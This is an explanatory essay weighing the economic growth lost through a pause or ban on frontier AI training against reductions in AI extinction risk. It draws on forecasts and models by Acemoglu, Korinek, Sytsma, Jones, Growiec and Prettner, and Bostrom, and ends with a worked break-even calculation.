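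One disagreement among economists is about which work AI can do. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, expects AI to raise US productivity by only 0.71% over ten years. He separates easy tasks, such as transcribing audio, from hard ones, such as diagnosing a cough or teaching teenagers, where it may take years to learn whether someone did the job well. He thinks AI can only imitate average performance at hard tasks, so displaced workers will move into jobs like nursing, where AI contributes little. Anton Korinek, of the University of Virginia, thinks difficulty is a matter of degree and that AI will keep mastering harder tasks. In his scenarios, growth reaches as much as 18% a year.

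Economists also disagree about how fast businesses can put AI to use. A hospital may have software that reads scans better than most radiologists, but it still needs a regulator's approval, an insurer willing to pay, and someone to accept liability for a missed tumour. Economists at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, expect such obstacles to limit AI's contribution to growth to about half a percentage point a year. The bank Goldman Sachs expects 1.5 points, reasoning that investors will pay to clear the obstacles if the returns are good.

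The most extreme growth forecasts assume that AI can do research, which is disputed. Electricity and computers made people permanently richer, but growth then settled back to its usual rate because new ideas still came from a limited number of human researchers. If AI can do research, the number of researchers could grow as fast as the supply of chips, and growth might keep accelerating.

In May, AI Frontiers judged that the evidence so far favoured the low forecasts. Fewer than a tenth of businesses in most sectors had adopted AI, and patents per researcher had not risen. But the high forecasts are mainly about later years, and AI already seems to be speeding up AI research.

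A training ban would lose only some of this growth. Businesses could continue adopting existing models for years, so the country would keep much of the gain that the OECD and Goldman Sachs describe. It would lose the gains from future models that can do hard tasks and original research. A government that believes Acemoglu would therefore expect to lose little by banning new models, while one that believes Korinek would expect to lose most of what AI has to offer.

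The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports what 69 leading economists expected between October 2025 and February 2026. They forecast that the US economy would grow by 2.5% a year up to 2050. They forecast 3.5% if, by 2030, AI outperforms all software engineers and can run a company as well as a competent chief executive. That would make the economy 25% larger by 2050 than growth of 2.5% would. They gave this scenario a 14% chance, and their 80% range for growth within it ran from 1% to 7%. Many expected slow adoption, an ageing population and shortages of power and chips to hold growth back, and some mentioned war or an AI catastrophe.

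The survey closed before Fable 5 and Astra came out, so the economists might now think rapid progress is more likely. It also didn't ask about a ban. But the gap of one percentage point is a reasonable starting estimate of how much a ban might reduce annual growth if AI would otherwise have advanced quickly.

### Losing growth for good, or only for a while

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for RAND, compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only helps human workers and researchers. In "Agent World", it can also replace them and copy itself. Across 1,000 simulations with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs, Tool World grew by an average of 2.0% a year, only slightly more than the 1.8% of an economy without AI, while Agent World grew by 5.8%. By 2045, Agent World's economy was on average 3.55 times its 2025 size, which the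 report elsewhere rounds up to "nearly four times".

A few runs with very high growth pull up that average. Agent World's median growth rate was 4.6%, and at that rate its economy would be only about 65% larger than Tool World's after 20 years. The result depends most on how many AI workers a given amount of computing power can support. Sytsma has no direct evidence on this and lets the number vary a thousandfold. In the model, economies where AI did less than a quarter of the research gained only slightly, while those where it did more than 90% were growing at least 25 percentage points faster than Tool World by 2045.

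Sytsma leaves out mass unemployment, energy limits and rivalry between countries, and assumes that AI safety is already solved. The 3.55 figure is therefore the loss from banning AI that would have been both very powerful and harmless. People who want a ban doubt that such AI is a real option.

Sytsma also calculates that Tool World's safety would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 years of current GDP to make up for its slower growth, or between 2.4 and 7.7 years if the growth gap continues after 2045. The low end of each range is for a more cautious planner, who gives less weight to the few runs with enormous growth. These figures are present values, meaning the sum today that would be worth as much as all the future gains. They use a discount rate of 8%, so a dollar next year counts for about 93 cents now.

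Postponing Agent World by one year costs about 0.6 years' GDP in the median run, and from 0.2 to 3.8 years' GDP between the 5th and 95th percentiles. This probably overstates what AI adds, because the calculation delays the whole economy by a year, including ordinary growth that a delay to AI would not affect. At 2% a year, ordinary growth accounts for about 0.2 of the 0.6.

A permanent ban could cost several years' income, while a short delay could cost a fraction of a year's. The cost rises quickly as the delay gets longer. Sytsma calculates that a two-year delay would cost as much as the most cautious planner would lose in total up to 2045. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since one is a median and the other adjusts for caution.

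### What a small risk of death is worth

US regulators usually value a statistical life at 10 million dollars. This figure measures what people would pay to reduce their risk of death, not the worth of any particular person. If 100 people each face a 1% risk of death and each would pay 100,000 dollars to remove it, together they would pay 10 million dollars to prevent one expected death.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the same reasoning to AI, as Gilson (2026) reports. If a life is valued at 10 million dollars, removing a 1% risk that AI kills everyone is worth 100,000 dollars to each American, more than the country's annual GDP per head of about 86,000 dollars. Jones cites COVID as evidence that people make such trades. He estimates that at the height of the pandemic the United States gave up around 4% of GDP to slow a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. At the same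 value per life, avoiding a 0.3% risk would have been worth 30,000 dollars a person, or 35% of GDP per head.

Jones ran 10 million simulations to see how much the country should spend on making AI safer, varying the size of the risk, its timing and how well the spending works. The best amount averaged slightly more than 8% of GDP, but in about a third of the runs it was zero, either because the danger was negligible or because the spending did nothing to reduce it. By the same reasoning, even a very large danger doesn't justify a ban that wouldn't reduce it.

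### Why it matters how much people value extra income

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, published in 2024, Jones weighs growth against survival directly. A planner decides how many years to run an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate *g* but has a probability *δ* of killing everyone each year. The planner should switch it off when

*δ* × *v* = *g*

where *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. One more year of AI makes people richer by *g*, but it also puts at risk lives worth *v* times what they consume. Jones takes *v* to be about 6 today, which is roughly what 10 million dollars comes to when spread over 40 remaining years of life.

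Suppose AI brings 10% growth and a 1% annual risk. At first *δ* × *v* is 6%, which is less than the growth rate, so the AI is worth running. But *v* rises as people get richer, because another dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. The planner stops when *v* reaches 10, because *δ* × *v* then equals the growth rate.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra income loses its value (the curvature of utility). If every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, making people 55 times as rich and accepting a 33% chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, the planner stops after four and a half years, having accepted a risk of about 4%. With an annual risk of 2%, the planner would not run the AI at all in either case.

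If AI also cures diseases, much higher risks become acceptable. The planner is then trading some lives against others, so it matters less how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider a planner's one-time choice about whether to build AI that would do every job better than people and raise growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, but might kill everyone immediately. With a discount rate of 3% and the assumption they think most realistic about how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as people get richer, the planner should build it only if the risk of extinction is below 0.28%. If every doubling of income adds the same well-being, the limit rises to 45%.

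These limits also depend heavily on how good life is today. The published figures imply that Growiec and Prettner's planner starts from a level of consumption about 47,000 times what a person needs to survive. With their preferred curvature, this makes a year of life worth more than 400 years of consumption, about 70 times Jones's figure of 6. The last column of the table recalculates their limits using Jones's figure.

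| Well-being from each doubling of income | Highest acceptable risk, as published | Highest acceptable risk if *v* is 6 |
|---|---|---|
| The same as from the last | 45% | 59% |
| 29% less than from the last (their preferred value) | 0.28% | 16% |
| Half as much as from the last | 0.001% | 8% |

Curvature still matters a lot in the last column, but the planner no longer rejects nearly every risk, which could change the decision. Growiec and Prettner list personal estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, including 0.38% from forecasters with strong records, 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei and 50% from Geoffrey Hinton. With a limit of 0.28%, even the forecasters' estimate would be reason enough never to build such AI. With a limit of 16%, the forecasters' estimate would support building it and Hinton's would support giving it up, while Amodei's range falls on both sides of the limit.

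Their main policy conclusion, that the world spends far too little on AI safety, still holds. Even when every doubling of consumption adds the same well-being, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. With *v* at 6, the figure is about 80%. They also warn that the real decision may be made by a few company heads and politicians who seem unusually willing to take risks.

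### Counting the deaths that AI might prevent

Growiec and Prettner compare building advanced AI now with never building it, and they measure its benefits as income. Bostrom measures the benefits in years of life and also considers building it later. He compares developing superintelligence to undergoing risky surgery, and uses the comparison to derive a rule for how long to delay development.

His figures of 40 and 1,400 remaining years of life mean that about 2.5% of people die each year without superintelligence and about 0.07% would die with it. Suppose safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe at a steady rate *r*. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

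(0.025 − 0.0007) / (0.025 + *r*)

If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the planner launches at a risk of 19%. If research removes half of it each year, the planner waits until the risk falls to 3.4%. The planner accepts more danger when research is slow because each year of waiting then saves few people from the AI, while many others die of disease and old age.

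Bostrom also reports results for a version in which life after superintelligence is twice as good, people discount the future at 3% a year, and they are mildly averse to risk.

| Share of the risk that research removes each year | Wait if the risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 4 days | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |
| 10% | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |
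| 50% | 4 months | 2.3 years | 3.6 years | 4.2 years |
| 90% | 7 months | 1.2 years | 1.6 years | 1.8 years |

Bostrom's paper supports a pause of several years for anyone who thinks the risk is high and research can reduce it, although it is often read as an argument against pausing. His simplest model gives a best delay of three to four years with the starting risk and pace of safety research in Gan's scenario. A permanent ban is much harder to justify this way, because it is the best choice only if the risk is very high and research can hardly reduce it.

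An earlier, similar model, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity as a whole. It also found that selfish people who want to live should be willing to accept more risk, because they give no weight to what future generations would lose.

The philosophical dispute is mostly about those future generations. Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, is dismayed by this because Bostrom's earlier work did so much to persuade people that the far future matters. He also complains that Bostrom's paper measures people's well-being and neglects what they want. He suspects most people would refuse to accept even a 1% chance that everyone dies in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population,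 a condition that Bostrom's paper does not discuss.

In reply to similar criticism, Bostrom said he considers this only one component of a more plausible moral view, not the correct view overall. That is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but it means nobody should treat the waiting times as recommendations. If future people count equally, even a small cut in the risk of extinction can justify a very long delay, as Bostrom argued in 2003. But governments rarely give much weight to people living thousands of years from now, so his narrower view may be closer to how they decide.

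The objection about consent is harder for either side to answer, because no government has asked the world's population whether to build superintelligence or whether to give up the medicines it might provide.

### A worked example

Jones's method can also be used to estimate how much a particular ban would have to reduce the risk of death to be worthwhile. Suppose the United States stops large training runs for three years and loses one percentage point of growth in each year. Income ends up about 3% lower than it would have been, or roughly $2,600 a year for each American. If the country never makes this up and there is no further growth, the loss has a present value of about $86,000 per person at a 3% discount rate. At $10 million per statistical life, the ban breaks even if it lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.9 percentage points.

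The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | Present value of the loss per American | Cut in the risk of death needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year stop, one point of growth lost each year | 86,000 dollars | 0.9 points |
| The same, but income then grows by 2% a year | 258,000 dollars | 2.6 points |
| The same as the first, but the economy catches up over the next ten years | 14,000 dollars | 0.14 points |
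| Three-year stop, four points of growth lost each year | 344,000 dollars | 3.4 points |
| Permanent ban, one point of growth lost each year, counted over 40 years | 373,000 dollars | 3.7 points |

The cost of a ban depends most on how quickly developers can catch up afterwards. If they can resume with better chips and ideas and soon reach the AI they would have had anyway, the ban costs very little. But critics of a pause fear this same sudden jump, so a government that wants a cautious exit has to accept a higher cost. The immediate shock matters less. A recession that cut output by 3% for two years would add about $5,000 per person to the cost, or 0.05 points.

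Delayed medicine could matter more than lost income. If the stop also postponed a superintelligence that would have prevented nearly all deaths, the extra deaths would raise the risk reduction needed to justify it by 0.75 points a year, to about 3.1 points in total. If the stop cut the risk by one point a year, as McAleese guesses, it would almost break even.

The method is harder to apply to very fast growth, because it treats a dollar as worth the same to everyone, however rich they become. At 30% growth a year, income per head would reach about 189,000 dollars in three years, compared with 91,000 if AI development stopped and income grew at an ordinary 2%. If the gap then stayed the same, the method would give a loss of 3.3 million dollars and a break-even of 33 points. If instead every doubling of income adds the same well-being and *v* is 6, the break-even falls to about 11 points. With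 Growiec and Prettner's preferred curvature, it is about 9.

A ban by one country may remove only part of the danger. McAleese's guess implies that a worldwide three-year stop would cut the risk by 3 percentage points. If an American stop achieved a quarter of that, it would cut the risk by 0.75 points, slightly too little to justify the 86,000 dollars. At that level of effectiveness, a lone ban is worth its cost only if a worldwide one would cut the risk by at least 3.4 points. If a rival would build the same system just as dangerously and only a little later, a lone ban would justify almost no cost.

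Most proposals look much better if safety research is as productive as in Gan's scenario. In that scenario, putting safety first means customers lose 13% of the value they would have gotten from AI services over five years. Even if those services were worth a million dollars per person, the loss would be $130,000 each. Cutting the risk by 1.3 percentage points would be enough to justify that loss, and the policy cuts it by 67 points.

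### What the method leaves out

The method's largest gap is that it cannot estimate how much a ban would reduce risk, which is the most important number for the decision. It only gives the reduction that would justify a ban. The actual reduction depends on how dangerous AI is, how fast safety research progresses and what rivals do, and experts' estimates of the danger alone range from almost zero to nearly 100%.

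AI that can do all research and run companies would bring the fastest growth, but it is also the kind people are most likely to lose control of. If Acemoglu is right about what AI can do, a ban would give up little growth, but it would probably also prevent little harm. It would be a mistake to combine his low estimate of the benefits with Hinton's estimate of the danger, or the growth Korinek describes with the forecasters' 0.38%, without explaining how both could be true.

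The choice of discount rate makes a large difference over long periods. In the first case in the table, a rate of 1% raises the loss from 86,000 dollars to 258,000, and a rate of 5% lowers it to 52,000. The calculation also treats the future unevenly, because it adds up lost income forever but counts only the deaths of people alive today. If it stopped counting income after 40 years, the loss would be about 60,000 dollars and the break-even point would be 0.6 points. If it included everyone who would never be born after an extinction, the break-even point could fall close to zero.

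Regulators designed the 10-million-dollar figure for small risks to individuals, such as those from polluted air. It becomes unreliable when the risk is tens of percentage points, because most people can't pay several million dollars to avoid it. The figure may also be too low for extinction. Growiec and Prettner suggest that people tolerate more risk to their own lives than they would to humanity's survival. Someone who takes a dangerous job expects family and friends to live on.

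An average loss of 2,600 dollars a head doesn't show how the loss would be distributed. It might fall mainly on shareholders, or it might lower wages for people who have little to spare. Most of the people whom a successful American ban would protect live in other countries. If Americans valued foreigners' lives as much as their own, the 0.9 points would shrink to about 0.04, since the United States has about a twenty-fourth of the world's population. An American government that counted only the benefits to its own citizens could therefore reject a ban whose benefits to the world would far outweigh the loss.
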